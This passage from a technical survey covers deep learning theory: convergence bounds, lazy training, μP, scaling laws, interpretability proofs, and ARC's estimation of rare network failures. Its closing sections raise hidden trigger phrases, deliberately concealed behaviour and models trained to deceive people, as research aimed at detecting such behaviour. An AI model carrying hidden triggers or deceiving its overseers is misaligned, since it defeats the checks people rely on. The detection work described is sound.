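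Early proofs for deep networks also needed very large widths. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) requires a width of order n⁴, and compares this with n³⁰ in a concurrent proof. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) improved on a requirement of n²⁴ for deep ReLU networks. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) needs only one wide layer because it tracks the last hidden layer's outputs instead of the whole kernel. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) and *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lowered the number of parameters required. The table ignores constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the data or the depth.

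| Source | Network | Requirement | With n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ units | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | n⁸ units per layer | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |
| Nguyen | Deep, ReLU | n³ units in one layer | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nguyen | Deep, ReLU, specially chosen starting weights | n units in one layer | 50,000 |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | One hidden layer | n² parameters | 2.5 billion |
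| *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* | One hidden layer, smooth activation | n^1.5 parameters | 11 million |

The lower requirements often come with stronger assumptions. Nguyen's n³ result, for example, restricts the distribution of the inputs. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) requires about n³ units, up to logarithmic factors, and presents this as the mildest requirement without additional assumptions. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, claim that a number of parameters proportional to n is enough, and that this is optimal to within a logarithmic factor.

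In the random-label experiment, a network with one layer of 512 units fitted over 99% of 50,000 random labels, and one with three such layers fitted them all, so most of these widths are much larger than necessary. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) notes that the smallest sufficient number of parameters is unknown even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The theorem by Du and colleagues applies equally to random labels, so it doesn't imply that the trained network will predict well on new data.

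Some later theorems bound the error on new data by assuming that the kernel can separate two classes with a margin γ. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves such a bound for a width that grows only as a power of log n. But the width also grows as 1/γ⁸, so a margin of 0.1 requires about 10⁸ units.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to networks with L layers. Its bound on the expected loss is of order L⁶/(γ²n), ignoring logarithms, where γ is the margin and n is the number of examples. With ten layers, a margin of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, that expression is 2,000, so the bound is useless unless the hidden constant is tiny. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*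 (2026) shows that deep ReLU networks can generalise at least about as well as classical kernel methods, but it doesn't explain why they often do better.

### Lazy training and feature learning

In the neural tangent kernel limit, the features a network computes from a given input, meaning the outputs of its hidden units, are almost the same after training as they were when the weights were random. Researchers call this lazy training.

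Multiplying a network's output by a large constant can cause lazy training, as great width can. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 units is trained to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved, because each small movement had a large effect on the output. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and turned towards the three directions that the smaller network used.

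Lazy networks can need many more examples than networks that learn features. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 entries and the label is the square of the input's position along one unknown direction. A kernel that treats all directions alike must in effect estimate a coefficient for each of the 500,500 products of two entries. A network that learns features can align its units with the unknown direction. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on problems of this kind.

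Real networks often leave the lazy regime. In one experiment, Litman and Guo found that the kernel's change from its starting value peaked at 4.8 times the size of the original kernel and settled at 2.4 times. But Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from already learned features, is nearly linear. The kernel may therefore describe fine-tuning better than the original training.

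### A limit in which features change

The network that Du and colleagues studied divides the sum over its units by √m, while mean-field theory divides it by m. If every unit moved by only 1/√m, the output would also change by only 1/√m, so the units must move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width for the network to learn. Researchers can then describe the network by the distribution of its units' weights, and calculate how that distribution changes, instead of tracking each unit.

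Maximal update parameterisation (μP) extends this idea to deep networks by specifying how the starting weights and the learning rate (the size of each training step) should change with width. Suppose a unit adds up m inputs and training moves each weight by about η per step. If these changes all shift the sum in the same direction, it changes by about ηm, as in the explanation of adversarial examples. A layer 32 times as wide therefore needs 1/32 of the learning rate to change its outputs by the same amount.

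According to Simon and colleagues, every way of scaling these settings with width that neither diverges nor becomes trivial leads either to a limit where features stay frozen or to one where they evolve.

Developers can't afford to train a very large model many times to find the best learning rate. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment with transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the models grew wider under the usual parameterisation, but stayed nearly constant under μP. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use the same base setting for a large one.

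The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It describes networks of infinite width, while developers use widths far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer works only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. Extending the method to depth is less settled. Multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth gives two different limits, and Simon and colleagues write that it isn't yet clear which matters more. A good learning rate also doesn't guarantee anything about the trained model's answers.

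### Limits and scaling laws

A neural scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of finite training runs. Within one family of architectures, test loss usually falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation used. For example, if the loss falls by 5% each time a model doubles in size, ten doublings should reduce it by about 40%.

A theorem about a limit is certain if its assumptions hold, but it can't predict a particular network's loss unless it also bounds how far that network is from the limit. Scaling laws predict the loss of real networks by extrapolating a measured pattern, which isn't guaranteed to continue. Suppose three models, each twice as large as the one before, have losses of 4.00, 3.80 and 3.61. A pure power law and one that levels off at 1.5 both fit these losses to within 0.004. For a model 1,024 times larger than the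 third, the first predicts a loss of 2.16 and the second 2.40.

Scaling laws are good evidence for planning the next training run if the method and kind of data stay the same. Like the bounds for language models, they concern only average loss. Despite many proposed explanations, researchers don't know what determines the exponents. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict them in advance for realistic data and architectures.

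Infinite-width theory can't explain scaling laws by itself. If the width becomes infinite while the training set stays the same, the network can fit every example, and loss no longer varies with model size. A theory of scaling laws probably has to let the width and the training set grow together, and the result can depend on their ratio.

### The case for learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, Simon and colleagues argue that these results are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. They cite five kinds of evidence:

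- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly
- limits such as infinite width
- simple empirical laws, including scaling laws
- theories of training settings, such as μP
- patterns that recur across architectures and kinds of data

One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the training loss. On a loss ½sθ² with curvature s, a gradient step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηs, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last if s exceeds 2/η. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full dataset at each step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Later work explained why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

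The recurring patterns are less precise. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and networks trained on different tasks often develop similar internal features. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar the features seem depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

They explicitly prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. This is a reasonable way to study training, and physicists have made great progress by describing gases without following each molecule. It's less helpful when rare failures matter. A successful theory of this kind might predict the digit network's 1.64% test error before anyone trained it, but it wouldn't show which sevens have an adversarial example nearby.

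Some doubt that such a theory is possible, since decades of work haven't produced one. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently had so much to measure, thanks to large networks, and that other sciences also took decades. That is a reason to keep trying, but not evidence that a theory exists. Another objection is that language models are too complex. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts can be useful on their own, which μP supports well.

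Others argue that the structure of data matters more than the network, or that microscopic theories can't explain a model's high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is also needed, and expect other fields to study models at higher levels, much as biology and psychology complement physics. They also think it unlikely that AI will work out the theory suddenly and without human scientists. Their view seems less certain after the Fermat proof, although that proof followed a published route.

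Wilson thinks long-standing theory already explains much of generalisation. This is a different challenge, because it makes a new theory seem less necessary. Simon and colleagues agree that networks probably favour simple functions, but want to know how training and architecture produce that preference.

### A theory for kernels that change

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (May 2026), Litman and Guo try to remove the restriction to lazy training. They recalculate the kernel throughout a real training run and add up its effects, so their main identities apply to finite networks whose features change.

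Litman and Guo divide the possible patterns of error on the training set into two groups. The signal channel contains patterns that training reduced, and the reservoir contains patterns that it left unchanged. Suppose the training set contains the same image twice, labelled 0 once and 1 once. The network must give both copies the same output, so it can learn the average, ½, but can't reduce the disagreement between the labels, which is therefore in the reservoir. They prove that patterns in the reservoir have no effect on any test prediction, because training can change test outputs only by moving parameters, and these patterns don't move them.

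This explains less about memorisation than they suggest. They say their theory explains benign overfitting because the noise ends up in the reservoir. But by their formula for squared loss, an error pattern in the reservoir stays in the training error. So if a network fits every label exactly, none of its initial error can have been in the reservoir. The result is more useful when training stops before the fit is complete.

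A second theorem states that, for quadratic losses, changes in the test outputs are an exact linear function of changes in the training outputs. It needs no assumption about width, but the linear function is calculated from the kernel between training and test inputs along the completed run, so the theorem describes how the network generalised without predicting beforehand that it would. In the accompanying experiment, the calculated test changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones but a relative error of 16.5%. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, which may account for some of the error.

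The argument that training suppresses noise within the signal channel uses a random walk. After 10,000 steps, pushes of +1 add up to 10,000, while random pushes of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 100. But a wrong label pushes in the same direction each time training returns to it. The theorem therefore assumes that replacing examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by only about 1/n. This is a strong assumption for a network that can memorise individual examples, and it is close to what a theory of generalisation needs to prove.

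Litman and Guo also derive a training rule that updates a parameter only if the square of its average gradient over a batch of b examples exceeds the gradient's variance divided by b − 1. On a small division task in modular arithmetic, a transformer trained this way reached 95% accuracy on new examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard training method. When they fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on preference data in which 30% of the choices were reversed, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results are promising for the rule, but ignoring inconsistent gradients could help with noisy data even if the broader theory were wrong.

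## Proofs and estimates that use a network's internal structure

The proof about the highest-score loop was short because every variable in the loop had a known meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such meanings from trained weights by working out which algorithm a network has learned. In very small networks, this has made proofs millions of times shorter, though the bounds they prove are weaker. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, uses internal structure to estimate, rather than prove, how often a network fails. Its estimates beat random sampling on some networks with random weights, but it has no comparable result for trained networks.

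### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with 8,320 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The aim is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all these inputs, not just near a few of them. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation, applied to any network of this design, never gives more than the network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on one network's weights to give a bound for that network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

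The networks all learned roughly the same method. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4 times for each increase of 1 in the number. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 25, the 30 gets about 480 times as much weight. The network then raises each number's output score in proportion to its weight. This step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

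### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average. Suppose the network answers 40 whenever the input ends in 20 and the other positions contain only 40, 20 and 5, and also whenever they contain only 40, 20 and 12. Then it must also answer 40 for the input (5, 12, 40, 20). This reduces the number of cases from order 64⁴ to order 64³, and storing intermediate results saves much more work.

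Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by bounding parts of the network separately, but the resulting bound can be much too loose. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. The first is 10 if y = 0 and 0 if y = 1. The second is 0 if y = 0 and 10 if y = 1, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The lead is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low to prove that the network answers correctly. Someone who knows that z hardly matters can move the second part's average for each y into the first part, which is then always 10. The remainder, bounded separately, is at least −1, so the new bound is 10 − 1 = 9.

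| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

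The direct path is the route from the last number to the output that bypasses the attention head. This path contributes almost nothing to the answer, but a crude bound on the error from simplifying it makes the whole proof useless.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. They also counted how many numbers each strategy leaves for someone to measure. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each possible output score on each input. The proof with three different numbers leaves about 16,000, and the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. At a given proof length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. A bound can therefore also test an explanation, because an explanation that leaves out something important leads to a weak bound.

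Two later studies extended the method to other small networks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine permutations of five objects. Its proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied transformers that add numbers and return a remainder. It analysed a layer of ReLUs, which the networks of Gross and colleagues lack. All these tasks have exact specifications and few enough inputs to check one by one, so the proofs demonstrate a method but do not yet establish anything that brute force could not.

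### Why small unexplained errors add up

In the 151 transformers, one simple pattern in the attention weights, a preference for larger numbers, is about 600 times as strong as the next. Replacing the attention matrix with this pattern alone causes little error. But the matrix is a product of four smaller ones, which Gross and colleagues tried to avoid multiplying out in order to keep the proof compact. When they simplified each one separately and assumed the worst possible combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound became trivial.

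A rough calculation shows how this happens. Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have errors of equal size with random signs, the errors add up to about √32, or 5.7, times a single error. The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to 32 times a single error, so it is about 5.7 times too large after one multiplication and about 180 times too large after three. In a model where each sum has 4,096 terms, the bound would be 64 times too large after one multiplication.

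A proof could avoid this if someone could explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, because what remains after removing the main pattern looks like noise. They suggest that researchers might have to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones, as ARC, one of the project's funders, is trying to do.

### Circuits that provably match a network

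Proofs can also be used to check explanations. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test this, they fix the outputs of all other parts and see whether the network still gives the same answers, usually on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this sample with two kinds of worst-case guarantee:

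- For every input within a given distance of some chosen images, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most δ, with the other parts fixed at constant values.
- For each chosen image, the two outputs differ by at most δ even if the other parts take any values that they could take on inputs from a given region.

To prove such a claim, they joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and used α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. They did this for vision networks that are standard in verification research. Circuits that other methods had found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

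They also guarantee that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary, under several definitions of varying strictness. Suppose three components output A, B and B, and the network combines them by exclusive or, which gives A because the two copies of B cancel. Removing any one component changes the answer, but removing both copies of B does not. A method that only tries removing one component at a time would therefore keep all three. Even guaranteeing that no single component can be removed may take a number of verification runs that grows with the square of the number of components.

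These guarantees establish that the circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network under the stated conditions, but researchers still have to work out what the circuit computes. The verifier has to process the whole network as well as the circuit, so the guarantees don't make large networks easier to verify.

### Estimating by assuming independence

Instead of proving that errors can't combine badly, one can assume that they are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

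10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas seeing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

A proof based on the same three numbers can establish only that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶, because the conditions might always occur together. If someone notices that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². A heuristic explanation of a network describes such dependencies, which an algorithm can use to correct its estimates.

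The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the computation and never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, illustrates this with prime factors. A whole number is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 of the numbers up to 2³⁰ and finds 520 with the value +1 and 480 with −1, the sampling estimate of the average value is 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate assumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to have either value, regardless of the others, and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The sampling estimate is probably further from the truth, since mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero as the range grows, though they have not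 proved that the values behave as if independent, as the mechanistic estimate assumes.

Assumptions of this kind can fail. ARC relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that a very surprising pattern always has a reason, and has formally conjectured a computational version of it. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose testing the conjecture on random networks whose activation functions average to zero. These networks' outputs are nearly independent, so an extreme pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

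### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as good as sampling. Let M be an architecture that takes a context c and an input x and returns a number. The principle states that there is an estimator G for M and, for all parameters θ, an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
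- The average over random contexts of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − Eₓ[M(c, x)])² is at most ε² times the average variance of M(c, x).
- G is mechanistic.

Here Eₓ is the average over random inputs, and the variance is also over inputs. The second condition allows the same expected squared error as 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, G must be as accurate as 10,000 samples and take about the same time. The context prevents π from just containing the answer.

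The principle isn't fully formal, because nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely. It is also only a claim that an explanation exists. In a stronger version, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as training does.

An estimator could match sampling and still fail to detect rare failures. If a network fails with a small probability p, an estimate of zero has a squared error of p², while the variance is about p. Zero therefore satisfies the second condition whenever p is below about ε². An estimator with time for 10,000 runs could report zero for every failure rarer than one in 10,000. The Alignment Research Center expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

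### Results for networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of fully connected layers (MLPs) with random weights. Its algorithm uses a given network's weights to estimate the network's average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network.

This is easy in the first layer. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. If each input has mean 0 and variance 1, the variance σ² of the weighted sum equals the sum of the squared weights, and the average output of a ReLU is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Sampling would need about 21,000 inputs to estimate this average with a standard error of 1% of its value.

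Later layers are harder because their inputs are neither exactly Gaussian nor independent. The algorithm tracks cumulants, which describe a distribution's averages, covariances and, at higher orders, how far it departs from a Gaussian. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, if the required error is at most of order 1/n. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and bounds the error only on average over random weights. It is also asymptotic, so they tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. It outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers,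 it did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised program often took longer to run than sampling.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could reliably detect.

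Depth remains a problem. The first phase of a public contest that ARC sponsored in 2026 used networks with 256 units per layer and 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers chose wider and shallower networks, with 1,024 units per layer and 16 layers, to make methods based on cumulants more competitive.

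### Trained networks and rare outputs of language models

Training makes estimation harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that some high-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network, so the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. It has not published an algorithm that matches sampling for trained networks in general.

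Its earlier experiments did use trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers, and compared methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token next on inputs drawn from a specified distribution. The true probabilities, measured using about four billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

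The study compared importance sampling, described earlier, with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores, and calculates the probability of the rare token from that distribution. One version splits the model's final internal values into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

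Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output, which may be impossible if the trigger works like a password. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team then turned to theoretical work on simpler models, such as networks with random weights.

### Objections and ARC's replies

Explanations may be too large for anyone to understand. The matching sampling principle allows an explanation as long as the network's list of parameters, and reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take more than 30,000 years. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this, because an algorithm would use the explanation and no person would need to read it. If finding the explanation took as long as training the network, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for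 avoiding a catastrophe. This answer is reasonable if such explanations can be found automatically, but so far researchers only hope that they can be.

A harder objection is that an explanation of ordinary performance may miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves badly only when it reads one particular phrase, an explanation of its low average loss could be almost perfectly accurate without mentioning that phrase. Someone could also hide the behaviour deliberately. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that studying its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs.

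The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds by proposing to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It also describes a related idea, detecting when a model gives a good answer for an unusual reason, but says nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture. Nobody has a formula for the inputs that people will give a language model either, so it proposes learning the distribution of inputs from samples and analysing only the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to deceive people but has not shaped the world to do so.

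Heuristic estimates also come with no proof that they are accurate. In the example of the three conditions, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would be too low by a factor of a trillion if the conditions always occurred together, and the calculation wouldn't show the error. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true either. It replies that a solution to the stronger version of its principle would guarantee accuracy on average over the random choices made in training. That would be a statistical guarantee about the procedure, so its estimate for a particular network could still be wrong.

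Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for trained networks is not much harder than training them, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.
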